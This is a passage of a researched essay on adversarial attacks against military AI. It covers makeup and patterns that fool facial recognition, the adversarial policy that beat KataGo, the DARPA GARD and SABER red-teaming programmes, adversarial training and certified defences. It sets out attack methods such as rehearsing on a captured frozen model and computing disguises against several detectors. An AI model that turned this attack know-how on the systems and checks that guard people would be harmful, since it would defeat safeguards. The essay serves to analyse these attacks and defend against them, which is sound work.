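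Painted faces would not have protected anyone in the known cases of drones killing without a human decision. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that a manufacturer sent out ten drones near Bakhmut, set to destroy everything they met, and that two Russian soldiers died. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that an AI-guided Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia was heading for propane tanks when it hit a wall and killed three civilians.

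### What an opponent gains

Evasion helps a wanted person a lot at a checkpoint, because most people who pass are not on the list and a failure to match looks normal. If the army also uses the checkpoint to build its database, the person could wear the disguise the first time so that the stored template never matches their real face. At the gate of a base, evasion only gets the wearer turned away, so an intruder has to impersonate someone who is allowed in.

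Impersonation can also mislead surveillance. Sharif and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make cameras that are far apart falsely detect the same person. Several people wearing makeup to match one commander would act as decoys and could waste a good deal of an enemy's time.

A scarf over the face would probably work as well as a computed pattern against a drone searching for one person's face. Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that covering the face is generally simpler and gives stronger anonymity. A computed pattern is worth the trouble mainly where guards order people to show their faces or where a covered face attracts attention.

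A soldier checking someone's face from a metre away can tell them to take off their spectacles or wash their face, and can ask for papers. If the soldier's kit also takes fingerprints, the face matters even less. A disguised person is much more likely to evade a camera watching a crowd, because people normally review only the matches it reports.

Adding a second camera creates the same trade-off as RAND's combined sensors. Impersonation is harder if a gate opens only when both cameras match the face, while evasion is harder if a checkpoint stops anyone matched by either camera.

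Liveness checks test whether the camera sees a living face and not a photograph, a screen or a mask. They should stop many attempts to show a synthetic face to a gate, but a person wearing printed spectacles may well pass because the face behind them is real. Masks can sometimes pass too. Wei and colleagues describe 3D-printed face pieces that evaded four commercial services for detecting fakes, two phone systems and two access-control systems. They also note that the field lacks standard tests that combine multiple viewpoints, multiple kinds of sensor and liveness checks, so nobody can say how well these disguises would do against all three.

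### What a false match costs

Engadget's *Israel's military reportedly used Google Photos to identify civilians in Gaza* reports that soldiers pulled the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha aside at a checkpoint as he was trying to leave Gaza with his family. He says they handcuffed and blindfolded him, beat him and questioned him for two days, then told him it had been a mistake. He also says he has no connection to Hamas. An Israeli officer told the New York Times that the facial recognition software had at times flagged civilians as wanted militants.

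The harm could be worse if a match fed into a decision to strike. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, legal scholar Emelie Andersin points out that a face can establish who someone is but not whether the law protects them from attack. She also describes Lavender, Israeli software that scores people for suspected links to armed groups. It reportedly had an error rate of 10%, and one source spent only 20 seconds reviewing each person it recommended. It is not known whether Lavender used facial recognition.

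Even accurate facial recognition software produces mostly false alarms when few of the people it scans are wanted. Suppose 100,000 people pass a checkpoint where software compares each face with those of 5,000 wanted people, and it wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. It would wrongly flag about 500 people. If 50 wanted people also passed and the software caught 45, about 11 of every 12 alarms would be false.

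Suppose some of the wanted people start wearing disguises, and the army lowers the threshold to catch them. If accidental matches become ten times as common, soldiers will stop about 4,900 innocent people instead of 500.

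## Superhuman Go programs and the weakness of consistent behaviour

Patterned spectacles that fool a checkpoint camera once can fool it again if the software hasn't changed. The clearest evidence of how far an opponent can exploit unchanging software comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that loses to a novice but beats KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in over 97% of games.

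In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search program uses the network to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

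### Practising against a frozen opponent

The attacking program is an adversarial policy, a way of acting, learned by playing against a fixed AI, that makes that AI fail. The team could run KataGo's network on any position and see its output, but did not use its weights. Training went as follows:

1. The attacker starts with a random network and plays against an early, weak version of KataGo.
2. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
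3. It learns only from its own moves, so that it learns to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Once it wins often enough, the team gives it a later version of KataGo to play, and then versions that search more.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. A hand-written rule about passing stopped this, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games. The team then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and this attacker found a weakness that has proved much harder to remove.

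The new attacker places a small group of stones that KataGo surrounds, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. In his commentary *Game analysis*, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, describes the trap as easy for a human to see and avoid.

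The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, though with only 50 games at each setting. Searching longer helps KataGo, but it is not a practical defence because ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, or six years on one graphics processor of the time.

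The attacker is otherwise a poor player. According to *Human games*, a page of the team's game records, a novice beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It wins only because of a specific flaw in KataGo. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the team knows, no one had exploited that flaw.

### How people learned the trick

Pelrine studied the attacker's games and then used the same method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, an online Go server. He captured the ring in the other game too, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* estimates that his amateur rank is about equal to an international master's in chess, so he is very good but well below the top professionals.

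Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Lantz reports in *go lives* that the Korean grandmaster Shin Jin-seo played KataGo in July 2026 with a two-stone advantage and won two games out of three. Shin does not seem to have used the ring trick. Knowing one flaw therefore far outweighed the difference in skill between Pelrine and one of the world's best players.

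Finding the trick took a large calculation, but people could then learn it as a general idea and apply it by judgement. An army could similarly use a captured drone to compute disguises, then give its soldiers a simple rule for improvising their own, such as which parts of a truck to cover.

### New attackers against improved programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting about one in 1,000 of its training games from positions in which a ring was forming. *Early adversarial training* reports that by May 2023 the resulting network, playing without search, beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games. The team then trained the attacker further against this network, and it started winning again by building the ring at the side of the board instead of the corner.

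In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One was to alternate, for nine rounds, between training KataGo to resist the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. For the other defence, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, because KataGo's convolutional network might have been unable to judge large groups as a whole.

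The table shows how newly trained attackers performed. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute that did the work.

| Program attacked | Method of the new attacker | Visits per move | Games won by attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 100,000 | 17.5 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65 |
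| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last attacker of the contest | 65,536 | 42 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78 |

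In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. Wu explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that this rule almost never changes which move is best, so the network seems not to have learned when it does. He also explains that the ring trick keeps coming back because rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, yet vary enormously in size, shape and surroundings. Each attacker finds and exploits one or two mistakes, which leaves many others for the next.

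The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker almost always lost once KataGo had 4,096 visits, and further training did not help it. But the contest's last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, after using about a quarter as much computing as the program it beat. Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against a fixed attack but much harder against an opponent who keeps looking for new attacks.

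Results against old attackers can therefore be misleading. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined a convolutional network with a transformer and cut an existing attacker's success rate from 70% to 24%. This is a real improvement, but a new attacker trained against the combined network might well succeed more often. KataGo switched to transformers for its training games in August 2026 because they are stronger and more efficient. There seems to be no published test of these networks against newly trained attackers.

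Both Go teams suggest training a program against a varied population of opponents instead of only against itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried two such methods on a different two-player task. The methods generally made the trained players harder to exploit, but a new opponent trained against each frozen player still learned to win more than half the time.

### The argument from consistency

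These experiments support part of a general argument about military AI, which runs as follows:

1. A model whose weights do not change gives the same answer to the same input. An opponent who captures a copy can therefore rehearse in private until something works.
2. An opponent who has no copy can rehearse on a substitute.
3. A trick that has worked once can work again.
4. The trick also works on every other drone or camera that runs the same model.
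5. The model does not grow suspicious after a series of odd events unless its developers have given it some way to notice them.

The Go results are very strong evidence that an attacker can rehearse an attack and then repeat it. The attacker practised on a frozen copy of KataGo and then won almost all of 1,000 games. The moves varied from game to game, but the attack kept working because KataGo misjudged a whole family of positions. A little randomness in a model's output would therefore probably not protect it.

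Evidence is mixed on whether an attack developed against a substitute model will work on the real target. The adversarial program trained against KataGo won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It was at a disadvantage because it kept predicting the moves KataGo would have made. Pelrine, who understood the idea behind the attack and could adapt it, won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. An army that works out why a disguise fools one model may likewise be able to adapt it to another, even if the exact pattern does not transfer.

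A disguise that fools one drone can fool every drone running the same model, although the Go experiments did not test attacks on fleets of identical machines. Suppose a truck's disguise has a 50% chance of fooling a given model, and fools it either always or never. If ten drones run that model, there is a 50% chance that all ten miss the truck. If they run ten different models that fail independently, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) calls reliance on one best model a "predictable single point of failure". An advantage of identical drones is that one successful update repairs them all.

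KataGo also illustrates the lack of suspicion. After losing 14 games to the same trick, the program on KGS was just as vulnerable in the fifteenth, because its network did not learn from the games it played there. A person can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while an attacker is still probing it. A military version could raise an alarm when a camera repeatedly records similar unfamiliar patterns, although someone would then have to check the images.

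The Go experiments do not show that an army could get this much practice. The attacker had unlimited free games, exact rules and a clear result after each game. KataGo also received the attacker's moves exactly as played, whereas a drone captures paint through dust, in changing light and with a camera of unknown resolution. The attacker had hundreds of moves to lead KataGo into the trap, while a truck may be in a drone's view for only a few seconds.

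Both players in Go can see the whole board, so a perfect player could follow a fixed strategy that nobody could exploit. KataGo's losses therefore don't show that consistency is a flaw in itself. KataGo loses because it misjudges rings of stones, and its consistency lets an opponent exploit that mistake repeatedly. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a player who always chooses rock will lose to anyone who notices, however well that player understands the game. Choosing a patrol route is more like rock-paper-scissors, while recognising a tank is more like Go because a tank should be identified as a tank every time.

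### The case for consistent machines

Armies have good reasons, most obviously testing, to want machines that behave consistently. If a model makes no errors in 3,000 independent trials, its testers can be 95% confident that its error rate under those conditions is below 0.1%. That figure is useful only if the model in the field behaves like the one they tested. A lawyer who reviews a weapon before its first use also has to know what it is likely to do, and investigators of a mistaken strike need to reproduce the error.

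Operators need consistency too. In *The Battle with Data*, US Marine officer Whitty (2022) warns that military AI may become predictable to an enemy, but he also expects anyone working with software that tells friend from foe to want a current, rigorously tested model. An operator who has seen a system handle a hundred similar scenes consistently can judge when to rely on it and when to check its output. If the system answers differently each time, the operator has to either check every answer or stop using it.

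Unpredictable machines can also endanger their own side. Suppose a drone chooses at random between two models, one of which misclassifies a certain friendly vehicle as an enemy one. The vehicle may pass under the drone safely several times before the drone reports it as a target. If the drone always used the faulty model, its own side would probably find the error in the first exercise. Nearby troops also need to know where the drone will fly and what it will react to.

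Human soldiers have habits too, so replacing machines with people would not remove predictability. Soldiers change guard at fixed hours, use the same roads and react to an ambush as they have practised. Feldman and colleagues compare combat between AI systems to martial arts, in which trained fighters strike by reflex at an opening and try to mislead each other. Still, soldiers' habits differ somewhat between units, and soldiers can warn one another about a trick by radio within minutes. Whitty points out that retraining a person for something new is much easier than retraining a model.

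The case for consistency is convincing under ordinary conditions. It is weaker when an opponent chooses the conditions, because an error rate measured on ordinary scenes does not apply to scenes designed to cause errors. A program trained to look for weaknesses found one in KataGo that years of ordinary play had not exposed. Testers can search the same way, and a model that stays fixed makes the search easier for both them and the enemy.

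A system can also vary its behaviour somewhat and still be reviewed. Feldman and colleagues describe how crews prepare Aegis, the US Navy's ship defence system. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior crew members studies the mission and prepares several sets of automatic behaviour, which the captain can later activate. The ship can then behave differently from one mission to the next, but only in ways the board has already examined.

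### Choosing between two models at random

An army could train two models, test both and let the drone choose one at random on each pass. Suppose a disguise always fools the first model and fools the second with probability *t*. Half the time the drone uses the first model and the disguise succeeds. The other half it uses the second, and the disguise succeeds with probability *t*. The overall chance of success is

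*½ × 1 + ½ × t = (1 + t)/2*

The disguise works 50% of the time if *t* is 0 and 90% of the time if *t* is 0.8. At 0.8, the second model reduces the opponent's success rate by only a tenth.

Further passes help the defender only if the disguise fails against the second model. Suppose the disguise either always or never fools the second model, and *t* is the chance that it always does. The truck then stays hidden for *n* passes with probability *t + (1 − t)/2ⁿ*. The first term covers disguises that fool both models, and the second covers those that survive only because the drone chooses the first model every time. The table uses some transfer rates from Go and image recognition to indicate realistic values of *t*.

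| Source of the value | *t* | Hidden on one pass (%) | Hidden on all of three passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 0 | 50 | 13 |
| Go attacker against Leela Zero | 0.06 | 53 | 18 |
| Altered images, ResNet-50 to a vision transformer | 0.46 | 73 | 53 |
| Pelrine against Leela Zero | 0.67 | 83 | 71 |
| Hypothetical high transfer | 0.8 | 90 | 83 |

The chance of staying hidden never falls below *t*, however many passes the drone makes. Choosing randomly between the two models therefore helps only to the extent that they differ. Feldman and colleagues warn that retraining a public model for a new task changes only a small part of the network, so weaknesses in the rest probably survive. Two models retrained this way from the same public model would probably share many weaknesses, and *t* would be high.

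The opponent can also raise *t* on purpose. An opponent who captures a drone will probably find both models on it, and can then compute a disguise against both, as Yeghiazaryan and colleagues did with three vehicle detectors. A pattern that has to fool both models may be less effective against each, so the defender may still gain something. But the drone also has to use its weaker model half the time, so if the two models recognise 95% and 85% of undisguised vehicles, it recognises 90% on average instead of 95%.

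A drone with enough computing power could run both models on every image and report anything that either finds. A disguise would then succeed only if it fooled both, which happens with probability *t*, compared with *(1 + t)/2* under random choice. As with RAND's combined sensors, this would also produce more false alarms. Random choice makes most sense for a small drone that can run only one model at a time, or where analysts cannot handle the extra alarms.

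### Updating the model

Frequent updates also change how a drone behaves. They protect it because the opponent may only have a copy of an older model, even though everyone knows the drone runs the newest one. Random choice instead keeps the models the same and prevents the opponent from knowing which one is in use. Each updated version behaves consistently while in service, so the army can test and approve it first. RAND's shelved models are a kind of update prepared in advance.

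An update helps only if old tricks fail against the new version. The Go evidence is encouraging for the defender. Training KataGo on ring positions made the original attacker almost useless, and in the nine-round contest the attacker's side used 18 times as much computing as the defender's. But KataGo's developer knew about the trick because the researchers had published it and given him the games, and an army would seldom get such help from its enemy.

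The speed of updates matters as well, as Moore argued about tyres. Whitty compares a military model to a pilot who has to requalify regularly, and wants a test after each retraining to show whether performance has improved. Each test delays the update further.

He also proposes that US forces record which images and signals an enemy could have collected from their equipment. They could use the record to work out what the enemy's software has probably learned, then change a shade of paint or a radio signal before a battle. This would make the enemy's model out of date without US forces needing a copy of it, although they would still be guessing how far the change moves their vehicles towards the decision boundary.

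Updates may help an army more than they helped KataGo. The Go researchers could download each new network and immediately start training against it. An enemy would usually have to capture another drone, extract the new model and repeat the calculation, and by then the army may have replaced the model again.

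## DARPA's programmes for defending and attacking military AI

KataGo's developer trained the Go program to resist the first ring attack, but newly trained attackers kept finding others. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on both defending and attacking AI. Its GARD programme looked for defences that would work against many forms of deception. Its current programme, SABER, attacks battlefield AI to find out how it fails.

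### GARD, 2019–2024

GARD stands for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. When DARPA (2019) described the programme in February 2019, most defences protected only against attacks their designers had chosen in advance. According to DARPA's web page *GARD*, the agency wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and more realistic ways to test defences.

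Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, spoke of about 15 partners in an interview for Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*. Universities developed most of the algorithms, and Intel and Georgia Tech led one of the teams under a four-year contract. Companies did most of the work on testing. DARPA (2021) lists the tools that came out of it, all free to the public:

- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) gives developers a library of standard attacks and defences. It is older than GARD, which extended it.
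- Armory lets testers run known attacks against a defence in set scenarios, then change the scenarios to see whether the defence still works.
- APRICOT is a dataset for testing detectors against physical adversarial patches.
- A self-study collection from Google contains defences that are known to be broken, so that testers can practise finding the faults.

The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), DARPA's Matt Turek said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences and passed some of them to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. He gave no figures for how well these defences protect a military system.

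The later use of the tools is clearer. HEART, a software library for Pentagon testers, offers a selection of ART's methods adapted to military uses. It belongs to a set of testing tools run by the same AI office, which the Pentagon renamed the "Super Intelligence Office" in November 2026. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office's mission and existing programmes stay the same.

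GARD made less progress on theory. Draper wanted a measure comparable to the length of an encryption key, which indicates roughly how much security a user can expect, and said in 2023 that AI had no such measure. He also doubted that any single defence would last forever. He hoped that developers who shared the same tools could download a new defence soon after a new attack appeared. This approach would suit a company with connected products better than an army, which has to test each update before sending it to the front.

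### Adversarial training and its cost

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training. For each batch of training images, a program attacks the current model, usually with several small gradient steps, and then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct labels for the altered images. The next batch needs fresh attacks because the model has changed. In the notation of the fast gradient sign method, training looks for the weights *θ* that minimise the average of

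*max J(θ, x + δ, y)*

where the maximum covers every change *δ* that moves no colour value by more than *ε*. A ten-step attack needs ten gradient calculations per image, plus one for the training itself, so training takes about eleven times as much computing.

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, tests them mainly with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table gives some of its results, along with figures from two other studies. *SORA* (2026) presents a low-compute form of adversarial training that uses one attack step, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

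| Model | Images | Largest change per colour value (out of 255) | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 87.1 | 44.0 |
| Adversarial training, 2024 (top of the ranking) | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| Adversarial training, 2023 (top of the ranking) | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.2 | 42.7 |
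| Average of 30 defended models | ImageNet | 4 | 73.1 | 46.7 |
| SORA, small network, 2026 | ImageNet-100 | 8 | 57.3 | 18.6 |

The gain on CIFAR-10 between 2018 and 2024 is large, but the later model also learned from 300 million computer-generated images, while CIFAR-10 has only about 60,000 photographs. An army could perhaps generate that many images of enemy trucks, but realistic radar images would be harder to generate.

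Training that uses little compute can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of image. On microscope images of tissue, an earlier one-step method produced a network that was 74.9% accurate on clean images but only 1.9% under attack. SORA raised these figures to 84.9% and 35.5%.

The first and third rows understate how much ordinary accuracy is now lost to gain resistance, because the ordinary model in the first row is not the best available. The two rows differ by only about one percentage point, but the best ordinary model in Bunzel's data classifies 99.5% of CIFAR-10 correctly, so the top defended model makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on clean images. He argues that studies of defended models rarely report how well ordinary models do, which hides the loss of accuracy. Where he could match a defended model with an ordinary one of exactly the same design, adversarial training lowered accuracy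 by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include many older defences, and the newest models he covers date from 2024.

Ilyas and colleagues' account of faint patterns may explain the loss. A model that has to ignore every pattern that a small change can reverse loses information that helps it on normal images.

Whether a defence is worth its lower accuracy on unaltered images depends on how often the enemy attacks. If attacks always defeat the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10, the top defended model gives more correct answers overall only when the enemy has altered more than about 7% of the images. On CIFAR-100, where the best ordinary model scores 96.1%, the threshold is about 33%. Few drone images contain a pattern computed to fool a model, which counts against the defence. But the enemy will put these patterns on the vehicles it most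 wants to hide, so missing one of them may matter more than many ordinary mistakes.

### Guarantees about small changes

Adversarial training does not guarantee that a model will withstand a better attack. A certified defence proves that, for a given image, no change up to a stated size can alter the model's answer.

The linear detector with 1,000 inputs shows how a proof can work. Changing every input by 0.04 in whichever direction lowers the vehicle's score brings it from +2 to the threshold of zero. The detector therefore still reports the vehicle after any attack that changes each input by less than 0.04.

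A program can calculate the lowest and highest value that each sum in a neural network could take, one layer at a time. These ranges tend to become too wide. If a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, the pixel minus itself is always zero, but a program that treats the two terms separately gets a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Developers therefore train the network to keep its ranges narrow, which makes it less accurate. One such network in RobustBench's ranking classifies only 44.73% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under actual attacks it still classified 32.64% of all images correctly, and its resistance is proven for 32.24%, so the proofs cover nearly all the images on which it withstood the attacks.

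Randomised smoothing, the method that TrajRS applies to pedestrians' paths, works with larger networks. With images, the software takes the most common answer among many noisy copies. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning answer's share of the copies is at least *p*, the answer cannot change unless the attacker moves the image further than

*r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)*

Here *r* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and *Φ⁻¹* is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The software estimates *p* from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

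With colour values between 0 and 1, *σ* at 0.5 and *p* at 99%, *r* is about 1.16. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the guarantee then covers a change of about 0.003 to every colour value, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps. It also covers a change of half the full range to five colour values. Each pixel has three, so the guarantee does not cover a change of that size to every colour value in two pixels.

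Paint and tyres change pixels by far more than such limits allow. A white stripe on a dark green truck might raise the brightness of the pixels it covers by 160 steps, 20 times the limit of 8 in the CIFAR tests. The proof doesn't cover a change that large, though the model may still recognise the truck.

A larger limit would not fully solve this. The drone never receives a picture of the truck without its stripes, so the software can only certify its answer for the striped truck. If the software has mistaken the truck for a bush, the certificate will correctly guarantee that small further changes to the picture would not change that answer.

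### Finding and masking patches

A patch changes a few pixels a great deal, so some defences limit the area of the change instead of its strength. One such defence finds the patch and blanks it out before the object detector processes the image. Van Etten's patch detector could be used to find patches, but it missed two of his 24 new ones.

Another approach requires knowing only the patch's largest possible size, not what it looks like. The software covers one part of the image after another with a blank mask and runs a classifier each time. At least one mask will hide the whole patch. If all the answers agree, the software accepts them. If one mask gives a different answer from the rest, the software keeps that mask in place and adds a second one at every position in turn. If the first mask already hides the patch, the second should not change the answer. If the patch is still visible, one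 of the second masks will hide it and the answer will probably change.

The method is guaranteed to work if the classifier can recognise the undisguised object under every possible pair of masks. However, it is slow. With 36 mask positions, the classifier has to run 36 times for each image and another 36 times for each answer that needs checking, which may be too much computation for a small drone.

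Masks also hide part of the target. In TNO's tests, the larger random pattern roughly halved the detector's score on aircraft, and a blank mask of that size might lower it by a similar amount. If a truck is painted with stripes from bonnet to tailgate, a mask large enough to hide the paint would also hide the truck. Masking tyres spread along both wings of a bomber would cause the same problem. Masking is therefore most useful against a compact patch on a large object.

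### Testing by people who know the defence

A defence can look strong because it disrupts the attack program's calculations, even though the model is still vulnerable. Suppose software rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1 before the model receives it. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and the fast gradient sign method cannot use it to choose how to change the pixels. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating the gradient, then make changes large enough to alter the rounded values.

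Several published defences have failed in similar ways. One method, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the others to zero. A slight change to the image can alter which signals survive, so the gradient becomes a poor guide for attackers. RobustBench's standard attacks left one such model with 18.50% accuracy. More persistent attacks, including a random search that needs no gradient, reduced it to 7.40%. Attackers who designed their method around the defence reduced another model's accuracy to 0.16%. Four more defences in the ranking have less than 2% accuracy under attack, although they classify 89–94% of clean images correctly.

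Stronger defences also score lower when testers adapt attacks to them. A network called Stable Neural ODE scored 71.28% under the standard attacks, but 64.20% when testers computed attacks on the simpler model from which its developers had built it. Another, MeanSparse, fell from 75.28% to 73.10% when the attack allowed for its extra processing step, which moved it from first place to second. Bunzel still calls MeanSparse the most robust model because he uses the standard score.

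Because of such cases, the RobustBench ranking excludes most defences that rely on randomness or on a calculation repeated for each image. Its developers explain in the documentation that these defences often only make gradient attacks harder. They make an exception for defences with provable guarantees and invite outsiders to submit attacks tailored to a particular model.

An enemy may know less about a defence than these testers do, so the tests can make it look weaker than it would be in use. But the enemy may capture a drone and learn how its defence works. Such knowledge can help an attacker. PercepGuard, for example, missed nearly all the umbrella attacks once the attackers took it into account. RAND's shelved models and random choice between models need the same kind of test, by someone who has every version.

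### SABER, 2025 to the present

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) on 17 March 2025. The 24-month programme is meant to build an exemplary "red team", a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. The team will attack ground vehicles and drones that the US could deploy within one to three years.

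DARPA's *SABER* justifies the programme by saying that researchers have usually tested attacks under far more controlled conditions than a battlefield would offer, and that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. It says the security risks of battlefield AI therefore "remain largely unknown".

Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, thinks earlier work concentrated too much on the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he says an enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors and the data links. The red team may combine physical tricks, adversarial examples, cyberattacks and jamming, as long as they make the AI fail. An ordinary cyberattack that only shuts down the vehicle does not count.

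*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes two nine-month exercises. In the first, a driverless ground vehicle crosses rough terrain, and the red team tries to lower its average speed. The vehicle has cameras, thermal sensors, lidar, radar and GPS, so the exercise will also test the sensor fusion that RAND recommended but did not measure. In the second, a drone with a camera and perhaps a thermal sensor flies reconnaissance or strike missions, and the red team tries to make them fail.

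The programme scores the red team with the formula

*R = 1/(aP + bT + cC)*

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack, expressed on a common scale, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. *R* must rise by 20% between the first experiment and the third, and the goal for the fourth is 40%.

Suppose the weights are equal, *T* and *C* are both 0.5, and an attack slows the vehicle from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour. *P* is then 0.5 and *R* is 2. If a better attack slows the vehicle to 5 kilometres an hour, *R* rises to 2.4, which meets the 20% target. The red team could also reach 2.4 by cutting the original attack's preparation time and cost by a quarter each. A higher *R* alone therefore doesn't show that the attacks have become more damaging.

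Average speed is also an incomplete measure of deception. A vehicle that stops in front of a painted rock may be behaving sensibly, but its average speed still drops. If a vehicle fails to notice a ditch, its speed doesn't drop until it falls in.

DARPA awarded contracts to Lockheed Martin, BAE Systems and Kitware in 2026. Lockheed Martin's is worth $4.7 million and runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028, after a competition with 51 bids, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems received $3.9 million. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

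The plan allows four months of preparation before the first exercise. If those months run from the start of Lockheed's contract, the attacks on the ground vehicle began around June 2026 and those on the drone will begin around March 2027. No results seem to be public yet, and some may never be published because Bastian's plan keeps part of the work classified.

### What official tests require

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in January 2023, requires tests of whether a weapon works as intended against opponents who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. NATO's 2021 principles for the use of AI call more generally for testing of safety, security and robustness. A tester could read both as covering deliberate deception.

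Bastian's slides from March 2025 set out six phases in which the Pentagon tests a system against cyberattack, from understanding the requirements to a full mock attack, but no equivalent phases for attacks on AI. He adds that no Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines for certifying or using an AI red team, and that there was no suitable testing ground. He was making the case for his own programme, so he had a reason to stress the gaps. Still, a requirement to test against an adaptive enemy has limited force if nobody has set out how to simulate one.

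### People as a defence

In his IEEE Spectrum essay, Danks proposes the simpler defence of keeping people involved in the decision. Tape on a stop sign may deceive a car's software, but a driver still recognises the sign. Adversarial examples often cause mistakes so bizarre that anyone who looks at the image will notice them. Danks writes that no ordinary deception would make an intelligence officer mistake a turtle for a rifle.

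This argument is convincing when a computed pattern causes a false alarm, because an operator who must approve a strike on a "tank" can see that the camera shows a school bus. It is less convincing for decoys, which often fool people too. Human review also offers little protection against a false negative, because the operator usually receives only what the software reports.

Danks makes an exception for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), where people cannot look at all the data. He considers requiring the software to explain its findings in enough detail for a person to spot an attack, but this would limit the choice of models and perhaps their performance. Sensors that filter data on board may also have discarded the evidence, and even if they haven't, people may not have time to examine it. He extends this concern to nuclear weapons, where people may still decide whether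 to use them but base that decision on a picture of events that software has assembled from corrupted data.

Spot checks could recover some of the missed targets. Suppose software examines 100,000 images and sends 1,000 of them to analysts, and 20 of the images it discards show a disguised missile launcher. If analysts also check a random 1% of the discarded images, they have about an 18% chance of seeing one that shows the launcher. Checking 5% raises the chance to 64%, but adds almost 5,000 images to the 1,000 they already review. Checks concentrated on likely hiding places would be more efficient.

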